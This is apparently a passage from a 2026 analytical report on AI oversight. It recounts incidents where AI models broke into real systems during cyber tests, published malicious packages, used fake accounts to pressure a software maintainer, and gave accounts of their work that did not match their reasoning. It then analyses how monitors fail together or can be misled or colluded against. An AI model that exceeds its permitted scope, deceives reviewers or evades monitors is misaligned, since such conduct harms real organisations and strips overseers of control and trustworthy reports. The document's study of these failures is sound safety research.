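- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and took data from that company instead.
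- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search for such incidents had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

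Anthropic then greatly expanded the search, to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one for every 69 million transcripts. When such runs are this rare, even an excellent reviewer will mostly raise false alarms. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had to check 9,200 false alarms to find the seven real cases.

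The wider search found all four known incidents, but this is only somewhat reassuring because Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the search. A harder test would be for outsiders to plant unfamiliar incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had not noticed sooner because it had built up monitoring of its internal coding agents during the spring but paid less attention to evaluations, especially those involving outside firms. For most of these, it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Better detection alone would not have been enough. In separate work on training, automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty exercises, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms.

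Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents from the first search. The safeguards it ships with one of its released models would have blocked all three, but Anthropic had switched such safeguards off to measure what the models could do. New monitors that can block actions as they happen also caught the behaviour reliably. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning misled the monitor too. This counts as influencing a monitor even if the model wasn't trying to.

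### What Anthropic changed its mind about

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. The models' reasoning included statements that they were in a simulation, and their instructions had given them grounds to think so. Anthropic later decided that Claude's stated beliefs did not justify such strong claims about its actual beliefs.

The company changed its view after experiments in which researchers restarted the models from particular points in the transcripts, altered the evidence the models saw, and checked whether their actions changed. Stronger hints that the setting was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly affected what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs without the surrounding context, were much more likely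 to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that two kinds of misalignment were involved. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue even when this could cause harm. The research model that had stopped on its own continued the attack in most of the reruns, which made it look less impressive.

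The company found no sign that the models had coordinated, hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond the exercise. However, one of its results suggests that Mythos 5 is somewhat sensitive to being watched. When researchers questioned it about possible harm, it was more willing to admit harm if they said no outside observer would see its answers.

These incidents led Anthropic to raise its overall risk rating in August.

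### UK AISI's own incident

UK AISI ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5 in July, but deliberately gave the model internet access so that it would have the tools a real attacker has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. UK AISI identified the incident before the end of July and published a report on 4 August. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

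Nine of UK AISI's 43 runs, about one in five, involved misbehavior, whereas Anthropic's first search found six such runs in 141,006. The rates differ mostly because all of UK AISI's runs had an open connection to the internet and probably very few of Anthropic's did. So UK AISI's figure is a better guide to how often Mythos 5 misbehaves when it can, though it comes from a small number of runs of an exercise that asks the model to attack things.

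A maintainer who reviews code before accepting it does a job similar to a monitor's, though this one was not monitoring the model. The use of fake accounts to sway the maintainer's judgment is the clearest attempt in any of these incidents to influence a human reviewer.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why the model had acted this way. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Mythos 5 was particularly prone to this, but the researchers found similar results in other developers' models.

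That second result is hard to explain as an honest mistake. Someone who fires a gun believing it is a toy has made a mistake, but that excuse is much weaker if they would have told you the gun was real if asked. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

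### When a model suspects a test

If a model can recognise when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves better as a result, the tests will make it look safer than it is. Similarly, drivers slow down for speed cameras, so average speeds beside a camera are a poor guide to speeds on the rest of the road.

Models now very often consider that they might be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, released in the spring, privately considered this in about 29% of transcripts. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) puts the figure at 96% for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 in one alignment evaluation. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's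 statement that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested.

The 29% and 96% figures come from different tests, so the difference between them does not measure progress. A model that considers whether it is being tested is not necessarily convinced that it is, and even a convinced model might behave as it would anywhere else.

Still, a simple calculation shows why the figures matter. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. Then

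misbehaviour rate in testing = *a* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 29% of runs, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 7.1% of all runs. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, they will see misbehaviour in only 0.4%. The model would look almost 18 times safer without being any safer in ordinary use.

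A model that suspects it is in an alignment test has a reason to behave well, but in a hacking exercise, the belief that everything is simulated can make it more willing to attack. Mythos 5 kept using this belief to justify its actions on the real internet. A high rate of suspicion therefore doesn't show by itself whether a test understates or overstates the danger.

Both effects complicate a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI. They agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. But they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

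The case for training rests largely on Anthropic's experiments. In a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning had also become less common across Anthropic's released models, and adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced it further.

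Awareness of being tested may explain these results, since all of the comparisons were tests. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Perhaps they would hold back if the surroundings were real, which would be good news. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 also said its surroundings were simulated when they were real. Because the replica was a simulation, it cannot show what the newer models would do if they had good evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results carry over.

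The newer models may behave better partly because of their training and partly because they recognize that they are being tested. Researchers could separate these explanations by changing how realistic a test seems while keeping the temptation the same. If the newer models behave better only in the versions they find suspicious, awareness of the test explains most of the improvement. If their advantage over Mythos 5 is the same in all versions, training is probably the cause. Comparing each model's test results with its behavior in real use, where there are far more transcripts, would also help.

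### Whether oversight is keeping pace

Before any of these incidents became public, UK AISI had examined the wider trend in a May 2026 study, for which it interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. It concluded that existing oversight techniques "largely work well for today's AI systems", but that they depend on features of those systems that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to game evaluations. The study identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Some of the decline could happen unnoticed, because many of the relevant features go untracked.

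The experts disagreed about several things that affect how serious this is:

- Future models might reason entirely in internal states instead of text. The experts disagreed about whether this design will take over, which would remove one of the best sources of evidence that monitors have.
- Some thought that watching and restricting a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm. Others thought developers would need stronger evidence beforehand that the model was aligned.
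- They disagreed about whether "honeypots", staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, say anything meaningful about what it would do elsewhere.
- Developers can train a model to support oversight, for instance by being honest about what it has done. It was not clear to the experts whether such training would carry over to real use.

The incidents provide some evidence on two of these questions. Monitors that could block actions would have prevented much of Anthropic's trouble, which supports those who favour restricting actions, although Anthropic built its newest monitors after learning what to look for. On honeypots, Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed such severe misalignment in its models, but it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. That is a weakness in the choice of tests and doesn't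 show that all such tests are useless.

The May report's lead author, Jordan Taylor, personally described the current situation as "pretty decent oversight", neither great nor terrible. In the report, Taylor and colleagues expect oversight to get worse unless developers intervene. Their estimates cover only the period before AI systems take over AI research completely, so they provide little evidence about the much more capable systems that MIRI has in mind.

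By December, UK AISI was reporting that many of the features that make systems monitorable were weakening. Some were weakening faster than Taylor and colleagues had anticipated in May. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recent models could solve much harder problems than earlier models without writing out their reasoning, and were better at leaving particular things out of it when told to. They also got past the monitor much more often than earlier models in a simulated test where it saw only their actions. They sometimes behaved differently when monitored.

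Some of these results sound worse than they are. Models still struggled to keep things out of their reasoning when it ran to tens of thousands of words. In the test with the action monitor, Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in most runs, UK AISI had switched off its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly every attempt that needed the most complicated actions. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. It had already written in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee it.

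In the incidents themselves, the systems were quite monitorable, but the people and programs that should have been reading the evidence either weren't doing so or reacted too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left more than 70,000 messages and files, and the investigators think they recovered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". Anyone who had read these records at the time would have known that something was wrong.

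This is encouraging in one way, because reading existing evidence sooner is easier than recovering evidence that a model never produced. Kapoor and Narayanan treat the agents' poor concealment as support for their view that dangerous behaviour will appear gradually. But the December results suggest that this evidence is becoming scarcer, so developers who put off reading it may find less of it later.

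### Task pursuit, carelessness or concealment

The agents' behaviour is fairly clear, but it has several possible explanations. They may have been pursuing a narrow task by any means that worked. They may have been careless about whether their actions would hurt anyone. Or they may have had a more general tendency to hide misbehaviour from the people and programs overseeing them, which would be the most worrying explanation for monitoring.

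The evidence for task pursuit is the strongest. OpenAI's agents misbehaved mostly when their tasks were impossible. Anthropic's models misbehaved while trying to solve the exercise they had been given, and in some cases they tried to stop it. Anthropic also tested the idea directly by training a model on 80 exercises where cheating could earn a high score. The resulting model would do harmful things for its score, including attacking simulated systems outside its own, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as much in the same simulations.

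That experiment shows that the explanations overlap. A model that pursues only a high score can still work against a monitor if the monitor keeps it from getting that score, as the instrumental convergence argument predicts. thezvi sees the same pattern in the Hugging Face attack, where a secondary motive was to gain knowledge and abilities useful for many purposes.

Training can also make a model respond to supervision that isn't there. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that never mentioned one, a habit it had picked up in training exercises that did. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the exercises.

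In the Hugging Face attack, some agents knowingly risked failing their own task to gather information that could only help other agents. Their behaviour served a shared effort to cheat the test, so it doesn't fit an account in which each agent pursues only its own task. An assessment of each agent's own incentives would not have predicted it.

Carelessness explains some models' behaviour better than others'. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, as you would expect from a model that had failed to check. Mythos 5 largely ignored weaker warnings. Together with UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 attacked people it would admit were real, this looks more like giving harm very little weight than failing to think about it.

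There is weaker evidence of a general tendency to conceal. In an earlier study, UK AISI compared what models told users with what they wrote in their private reasoning. Some tests placed a model partway through a task in which it had apparently already been reasoning about sabotage. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning and its account of its work disagreed 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. Because these artificial tests start with sabotage already under way, they provide little evidence of how often a model would begin sabotage.

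OpenAI's agents were trying to fool a scorer, not people, but that is also only partly comforting. A scorer decides whether the agent succeeds, while a security monitor usually doesn't, so an agent may have less reason to mislead the monitor. But the monitor does affect the agent's success if an alarm would end the run. Most monitors are also now AI models that read transcripts, which makes them very similar to the scorer the agents imagined.

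Researchers could distinguish the three explanations by changing one thing about the situation at a time.

| Change | Task pursuit predicts | Carelessness predicts | General concealment predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the task solvable by honest means | Misbehaviour mostly stops | Accidents still happen | Hidden misbehaviour continues if it serves some other aim |
| Make it obvious that the targets are real and off limits | Misbehaviour continues if it still helps with the task | Misbehaviour mostly stops | Misbehaviour continues but becomes harder to see |
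| Convince the agent that nobody will read the record | Little change, unless a monitor stood in its way | Little change | Misbehaviour becomes more common or more open |

The evidence on solvable tasks suggests that models misbehave in order to complete the task, since OpenAI's agents mostly went wrong on the hardest problems. Making the danger obvious gave mixed results, because Opus 4.7 responded to fairly modest clues and Mythos 5 did not. There is least evidence about how models behave when they think nobody is watching. The main signs are that Mythos 5 was franker when it expected no outside observer, and that UK AISI found monitoring sometimes changes how models behave. This is also the hardest experiment to do well, because a model that suspects a test may not believe researchers who tell it nobody is watching.

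The clearest evidence of general concealment would be an agent misleading its monitors when this could not help it with its task. Anthropic searched its own incidents for attempts to evade oversight and found none, but nobody has yet reviewed the OpenAI agents' activity after 13 July as independently.

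## Whether several monitors can fail together

In most of the 2026 incidents, monitors were missing, slow or covering other activity, so the obvious remedy is to add more. OpenAI already uses several layers of monitoring, the last of which is human responders. Whether such layers make the chance of failure negligible depends on how often they miss the same things.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

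Suppose three monitors each miss one harmful action in ten. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same action 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a gap in the logs they all read. The chance that all three miss is then

0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)³ = 0.01 + 0.0007, or about 1 in 93.

Each monitor performs as well as before, and nine-tenths of its misses are still unrelated to the other monitors' misses, but the monitors are now almost eleven times as likely to fail together.

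Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together for one shared reason. The nuclear industry led the work on such failures because they can undo the benefit of spare safety equipment, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The calculation above uses the industry's simplest tool, the beta-factor model, in which beta is the share of a component's failures that come from the common cause. The model assumes that every component in the group fails when that cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*.

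That assumption is harsh, since a real shared weakness might affect two monitors out of three. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a more gradual model for groups of language models. Each model's performance on a task depends on a random number *U* that all of them share, and on a random number ξ of its own:

Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ.

The model makes an error when Z falls below a threshold. One can think of *U* as how easy the task is for models in general, and ρ sets how much that ease matters. The table compares the two approaches for monitors that each miss one action in ten.

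| Number of monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if beta is 10% | All miss, if ρ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 31 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 64 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 600 |

In the beta-factor model, extra monitors stop helping almost immediately, because they can't bring the failure rate below the 1 in 100 that comes from the shared cause. In the gradual model, they keep helping, but slowly. For ten monitors, both models give a failure rate millions of times higher than if the monitors failed independently. The values of beta and ρ here are invented, and a developer would have to measure them.

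All of these figures also assume that an agent's harmful actions resemble the ones in the developer's tests. Adaptive failure breaks that assumption. Suppose one in ten harmful actions in those tests is hard to catch, perhaps because it looks like routine maintenance. Each monitor misses 82% of the hard actions and 2% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the monitors' misses are otherwise unrelated, about 1 harmful action in 18 gets past all three, nearly always a hard one. If an agent's behaviour has adjusted so that all its harmful actions are hard to catch, 55% of them get past all three.

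As with Ofria's self-copying programs, this can happen without the agent knowing anything about the monitors.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, their versions would fail independently. A computer would run all the versions and take the majority answer, so the other versions would outvote one team's mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs do fail independently.

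Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared their results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

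Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

In the published counts, an average version of the program failed on about 700 tests in a million, and an average pair of versions failed together on about 13. Adding a second version therefore gave a worthwhile improvement of roughly fiftyfold, but if the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been almost two-thousandfold.

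The students did not copy their shared mistakes from each other, since every one that Knight and Leveson had analysed was made by students at both universities. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. When asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

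About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may catch the mistakes that only one programmer makes and leave the ones that many people make. If the same is true of monitors, testing and repairing each monitor separately will improve it, but a larger share of its remaining misses will be ones that other monitors also make.

The experiment tested versions of one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that the idea has come back now that AI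 can write extra versions cheaply.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

The 27 students had different teachers, whereas language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of text, so one might expect the models' mistakes to be more alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this similarity in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

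Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two very accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. If each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82%: both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The measure, called CAPA, removes this expected agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

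A score of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. If the two models above agreed on 91% of questions, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. They would then both be wrong on 5.5% of questions, compared with 1% if they were independent. When there are more than two possible answers, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it can also account for each model's confidence.

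Goel and colleagues used the measure to study AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. Nine judges marked answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect without seeing the answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. One judge from the Qwen family, for instance, marked a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a larger Llama model on 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. The bias remained after the researchers allowed for differences in the models' accuracy.

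Monitors built from a developer's own models could have the same problem. A judge that shares a model's misconception will fail to flag the wrong answer, and a monitor might accept a bad justification because it would have reasoned the same way. The agent's own text can therefore make several monitors fail together. For example, the reasoning that led Anthropic's monitor to miss the Mythos 5 break-in could also have misled similar monitors.

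The same study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy. Within each band, the researchers compared only models from different developers, so that a company's models wouldn't look similar just because one came from another. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. Goel and colleagues warn that as models' mistakes become harder for people to find, people will rely more on AI to find them, while AI systems come to share more blind spots.

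Later studies mostly agree that errors overlap, but they differ on where the overlap comes from.

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying design.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
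- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave 15 small models questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The correlation was about 0.65 on measures that extreme questions do not distort. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

The last result suggests that buying a monitor from another company may help less than hoped. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls a difference in vendor weak evidence of independence, since vendors use overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same underlying models. It cites an experiment in which combining models made joint failures less common, but improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently.

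These experiments tested models on exam answers and forecasts, not on monitoring agents, and a correlation of 0.77 between forecasting errors does not mean that monitors share 77% of their misses. Still, the results make it a poor default assumption that monitors fail independently. Anyone who multiplies miss rates to estimate how often every monitor fails at once should first show that the monitors' misses are unrelated.

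How the monitors' judgments are combined also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

A developer can take advantage of that last figure by acting whenever any monitor raises an alarm. In the legal test, nobody could have known which model to believe, but a monitoring team can investigate every flag. This approach produces more false alarms. If fifteen monitors each independently flag 1% of harmless actions, together they will flag about 14% of them.

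### A supervisor with a reason to stay quiet

Monitors can also fail together because one of them, or the agent itself, has influenced the rest. Economists have studied a human version of this problem, in which a supervisor and a worker cooperate against the owner who employs them. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper whose model appeared in a journal the following year, describes a three-level organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. Tirole calls the owner the "principal" and the worker the "agent", but "agent" could be confused with an AI agent here.

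The worker makes parts, some of which are faulty. The owner sees that parts arrive but can't tell how good they are in time to adjust anyone's pay. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many were faulty.

If the owner can see every payment, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed wage, which gives the supervisor no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to the supervisor's report. The owner then learns everything the supervisor knows for the cost of the wage.

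Suppose the worker can secretly pay the supervisor. If a clean report earns the worker a $100 bonus, the worker can offer the supervisor $40 for one, and both gain. Changing the supervisor's wage doesn't help, because the pair can always choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and split the money. The report then contains no information, so the owner gains nothing by employing a supervisor.

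Tirole calls this an extreme example, and his paper suggests several ways to reduce the damage:

- If the owner can observe something related to true quality, such as later complaints, the supervisor's pay can depend on it.
- Short working relationships make secret agreements harder to enforce. Tirole thinks this helps explain why organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants around.
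- Smaller bonuses leave the worker and supervisor less to share, though they also give the worker less reason to work hard.
- Fixed rules leave fewer decisions to the supervisor's discretion.

A worker can also pay the supervisor to stop monitoring altogether, a case that *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds to the model. This collusion would be harder to spot afterwards, since the supervisor's reports would all be truthful.

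Training can give an AI monitor an incentive not to block the agent it watches. If a developer trains the two to maximise the number of tasks they complete together, every blocked action lowers the monitor's reward as well as the agent's. Scoring the monitor only on the accuracy of its flags avoids tying its reward to the agent's success. To do this, the developer needs some cases where they already know the right answer, for instance because people planted the harmful action.

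The comparison may understate the problem, because AI systems might cooperate without getting anything in return. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined partly because they thought they should help their peers. People do this too. Tirole cites a French sociologist who found that foremen in an accounting agency and a tobacco monopoly usually sided with their employees, which made it hard for managers to learn what was happening in the workshops.

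### Whether many AI systems could keep a secret

Eric Drexler, a researcher known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks developers can arrange AI systems so that collusion is a losing strategy even for selfish and extremely intelligent ones. He argued this in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, in response to a common fear that very capable systems would inevitably cooperate against the people using them, making it useless to have one AI check another.

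According to Drexler, collusion is easiest when the participants are few and similar, can communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, and can succeed even if some refuse to join. Collusion is also easier if they all know that these conditions hold. Developers can reverse each condition by using many different systems, giving some of them the job of finding fault with others, limiting which systems can message each other, and having each system answer one question at a time without a memory of earlier ones.

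If a single report is enough to stop a plot, adding monitors who decide independently makes the plot more likely to fail. If each of 20 monitors has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them stay quiet is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But if the monitors are so alike that they all report it or all stay quiet, that chance is 80%, however many monitors there are. Drexler's argument therefore depends heavily on diversity, and the studies of shared errors give reason to doubt that today's models are very diverse.

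The Hugging Face attack met most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. Hundreds of similar agents could exchange messages over several days, and the attack went ahead even though some agents on the message board did not take part. This is consistent with Drexler's view, since he would presumably have advised against nearly every feature of that arrangement. But nobody at OpenAI had meant the agents to communicate at all, which shows how easily one of these conditions can arise unintentionally.

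Critics of the argument reply that much smarter systems would find a way to cooperate that people had not thought of. Two systems that both want to avoid being switched off could gain from a deal even if they want different things afterwards. A developer might try to prevent this by rewarding whichever system reports the other. But systems that can predict each other's behaviour well might each cooperate on condition that the other does. People could not join such a deal because they can't predict the systems nearly as well.

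Drexler replies that he only has to show that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail do not refute him. This is logically correct and a good reply to anyone who says that collusion is inevitable, but it doesn't tell a developer whether a particular arrangement prevents it. His case is also strongest for systems that answer isolated questions. Software agents that work for days, share files and use the internet have many more ways to coordinate, and these are the agents that companies most want to use.

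Preventing collusion also wouldn't stop monitors from making the same mistakes. If ten monitors all misread a piece of code as harmless, none of them will flag it, and dividing them into rival teams won't help unless at least one can see the fault.

### People as another layer

Human reviewers seem like the best candidates for a different kind of monitor because they did not learn from the same training runs, but their independence depends on what and how much they have to read.

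Suppose an AI monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and a person misses 20%. If both examine everything separately, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 2%. But people can't read everything, so in practice they usually see only the cases that the AI has flagged. The person then has no chance to catch the 10% that the AI missed, and wrongly dismisses a fifth of the remaining 90%. Together they miss

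10% + 0.2 × 90% = 28%.

In this arrangement, the person usefully reduces false alarms but makes misses more common than if the AI monitor acted alone. Two stages of review can look like two layers of protection on a diagram even when the second stage increases misses.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily, makes joint failure more likely. People may accept a wrong answer or fail to look for problems the system did not mention. A reviewer who sees the AI's verdict before forming an opinion no longer gives an independent one.

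Fatigue has a similar effect. If only one alert in a thousand is real, a reviewer who dismisses every alert unread will be right 99.9% of the time and may go months without learning that anything is wrong. A second reviewer with the same queue is likely to develop the same habit, so fatigue can also make both fail together. Anthropic's reviewers also dismissed correct flags, though not necessarily because they were tired.

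Dependence is greatest when people rely on a summary written by the system under review. The worker in Tirole's model has to persuade a supervisor to change the report, whereas an agent that describes its own work writes the report itself. A reviewer who saw only Mythos Preview's accounts of its work in UK AISI's sabotage tests would not have noticed how often those accounts did not match its reasoning.

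Having another AI write the summary helps but doesn't restore full independence. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack found this when their AI readers adopted the attackers' point of view. People can avoid the problem by reading a random sample of the original records, but a sample small enough for them to read will seldom contain a very rare event.

### A monitor without goals

Drexler accepts that monitors might have unwanted goals and tries to stop them from cooperating. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead propose building a monitor that has no goals. Their "Scientist AI" would try to understand the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it. To use it as a monitor, a developer would ask how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high.

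The proposal includes several ways to keep the system from developing goals. One is to give it a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world, so that training can't reward it for changing anything. Another is to ask it only hypothetical questions. A prediction can influence the event it describes, as when a forecast of a bank run causes one, and a system that scores better when its predictions come true could learn to make predictions that bring about their own outcomes. It has less opportunity to do this if the question is about a world in which nobody hears the answer.

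If this worked, a monitor would have no reason to collude. It would gain nothing from an agent's success and have no future plans that an alarm could disrupt, so the instrumental convergence argument would not apply to it.

A Scientist AI would not remove shared mistakes. If it learned from much the same text as other models, it might have many of the same blind spots, and an agent's harmful actions might still be concentrated in them. Somebody would also have to define harm and choose the probability at which to block an action, balancing misses against false alarms. The agent under review would still have whatever goals it had before, and it could try to mislead the Scientist AI with false evidence.

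The system also might not stay free of goals. A developer could connect it to a program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve some aim and then takes that action. The combination would be an agent, even if the question-answering part was not.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. It is still a research direction, and the AI monitors that companies rely on in 2026 are mostly ordinary language models, so estimates of how well today's monitors work can't include it. A working version would be most valuable if it caught harmful actions that ordinary monitors miss. Researchers could test this by giving both the same planted actions and comparing which ones each missed.

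## What a record without detected evasion can prove

Suppose a developer's monitors have checked a million actions by an agent and found no attempt at evasion. This is good news, but it doesn't show that such attempts never happen, or even that they happen less than once in a million actions. If they happened exactly that often, the developer would still have about a 37% chance of seeing none.

### The rule of three

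Surgeons have the same problem when none of their patients has yet had a particular complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a simple formula for this, often called the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

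The 3 comes from the probability of a clean record. If each case goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases all go right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, and any higher *p* would make a clean record even less likely.

For the agent with a million clean actions, the limit is 3 failures per million. If similar agents take a billion more actions, the clean record is compatible with up to 3,000 failures. The true number could also be zero, since 3/*n* is a pessimistic limit, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism, so a developer shouldn't treat their product as an estimate.

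The rule makes three assumptions, and a system whose behaviour adjusts to its monitors can break all of them.

- **The trials are independent.** If an agent behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test, a million test-like situations are closer to one observation than to a million.
- **Conditions stay the same.** The next billion actions have to be like the first million. But developers release new models every few months and give them more access, and an agent that behaves well only while it has little access will pass every check made before then.
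- **Someone would see a failure.** If monitors catch only a fraction *d* of failures, the limit rises to 3/(*n* × *d*). With one failure in ten caught, it is 30 per million. If the agent's behaviour has adjusted so that *d* is close to zero, no number of clean actions gives a useful limit.

The last assumption can also fail for more ordinary reasons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on the contractor chats until April 2026. Anthropic's record of cybersecurity tests also appeared to contain no break-ins in June 2026, although it already included some from January and April.

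### A billion hours without a failure

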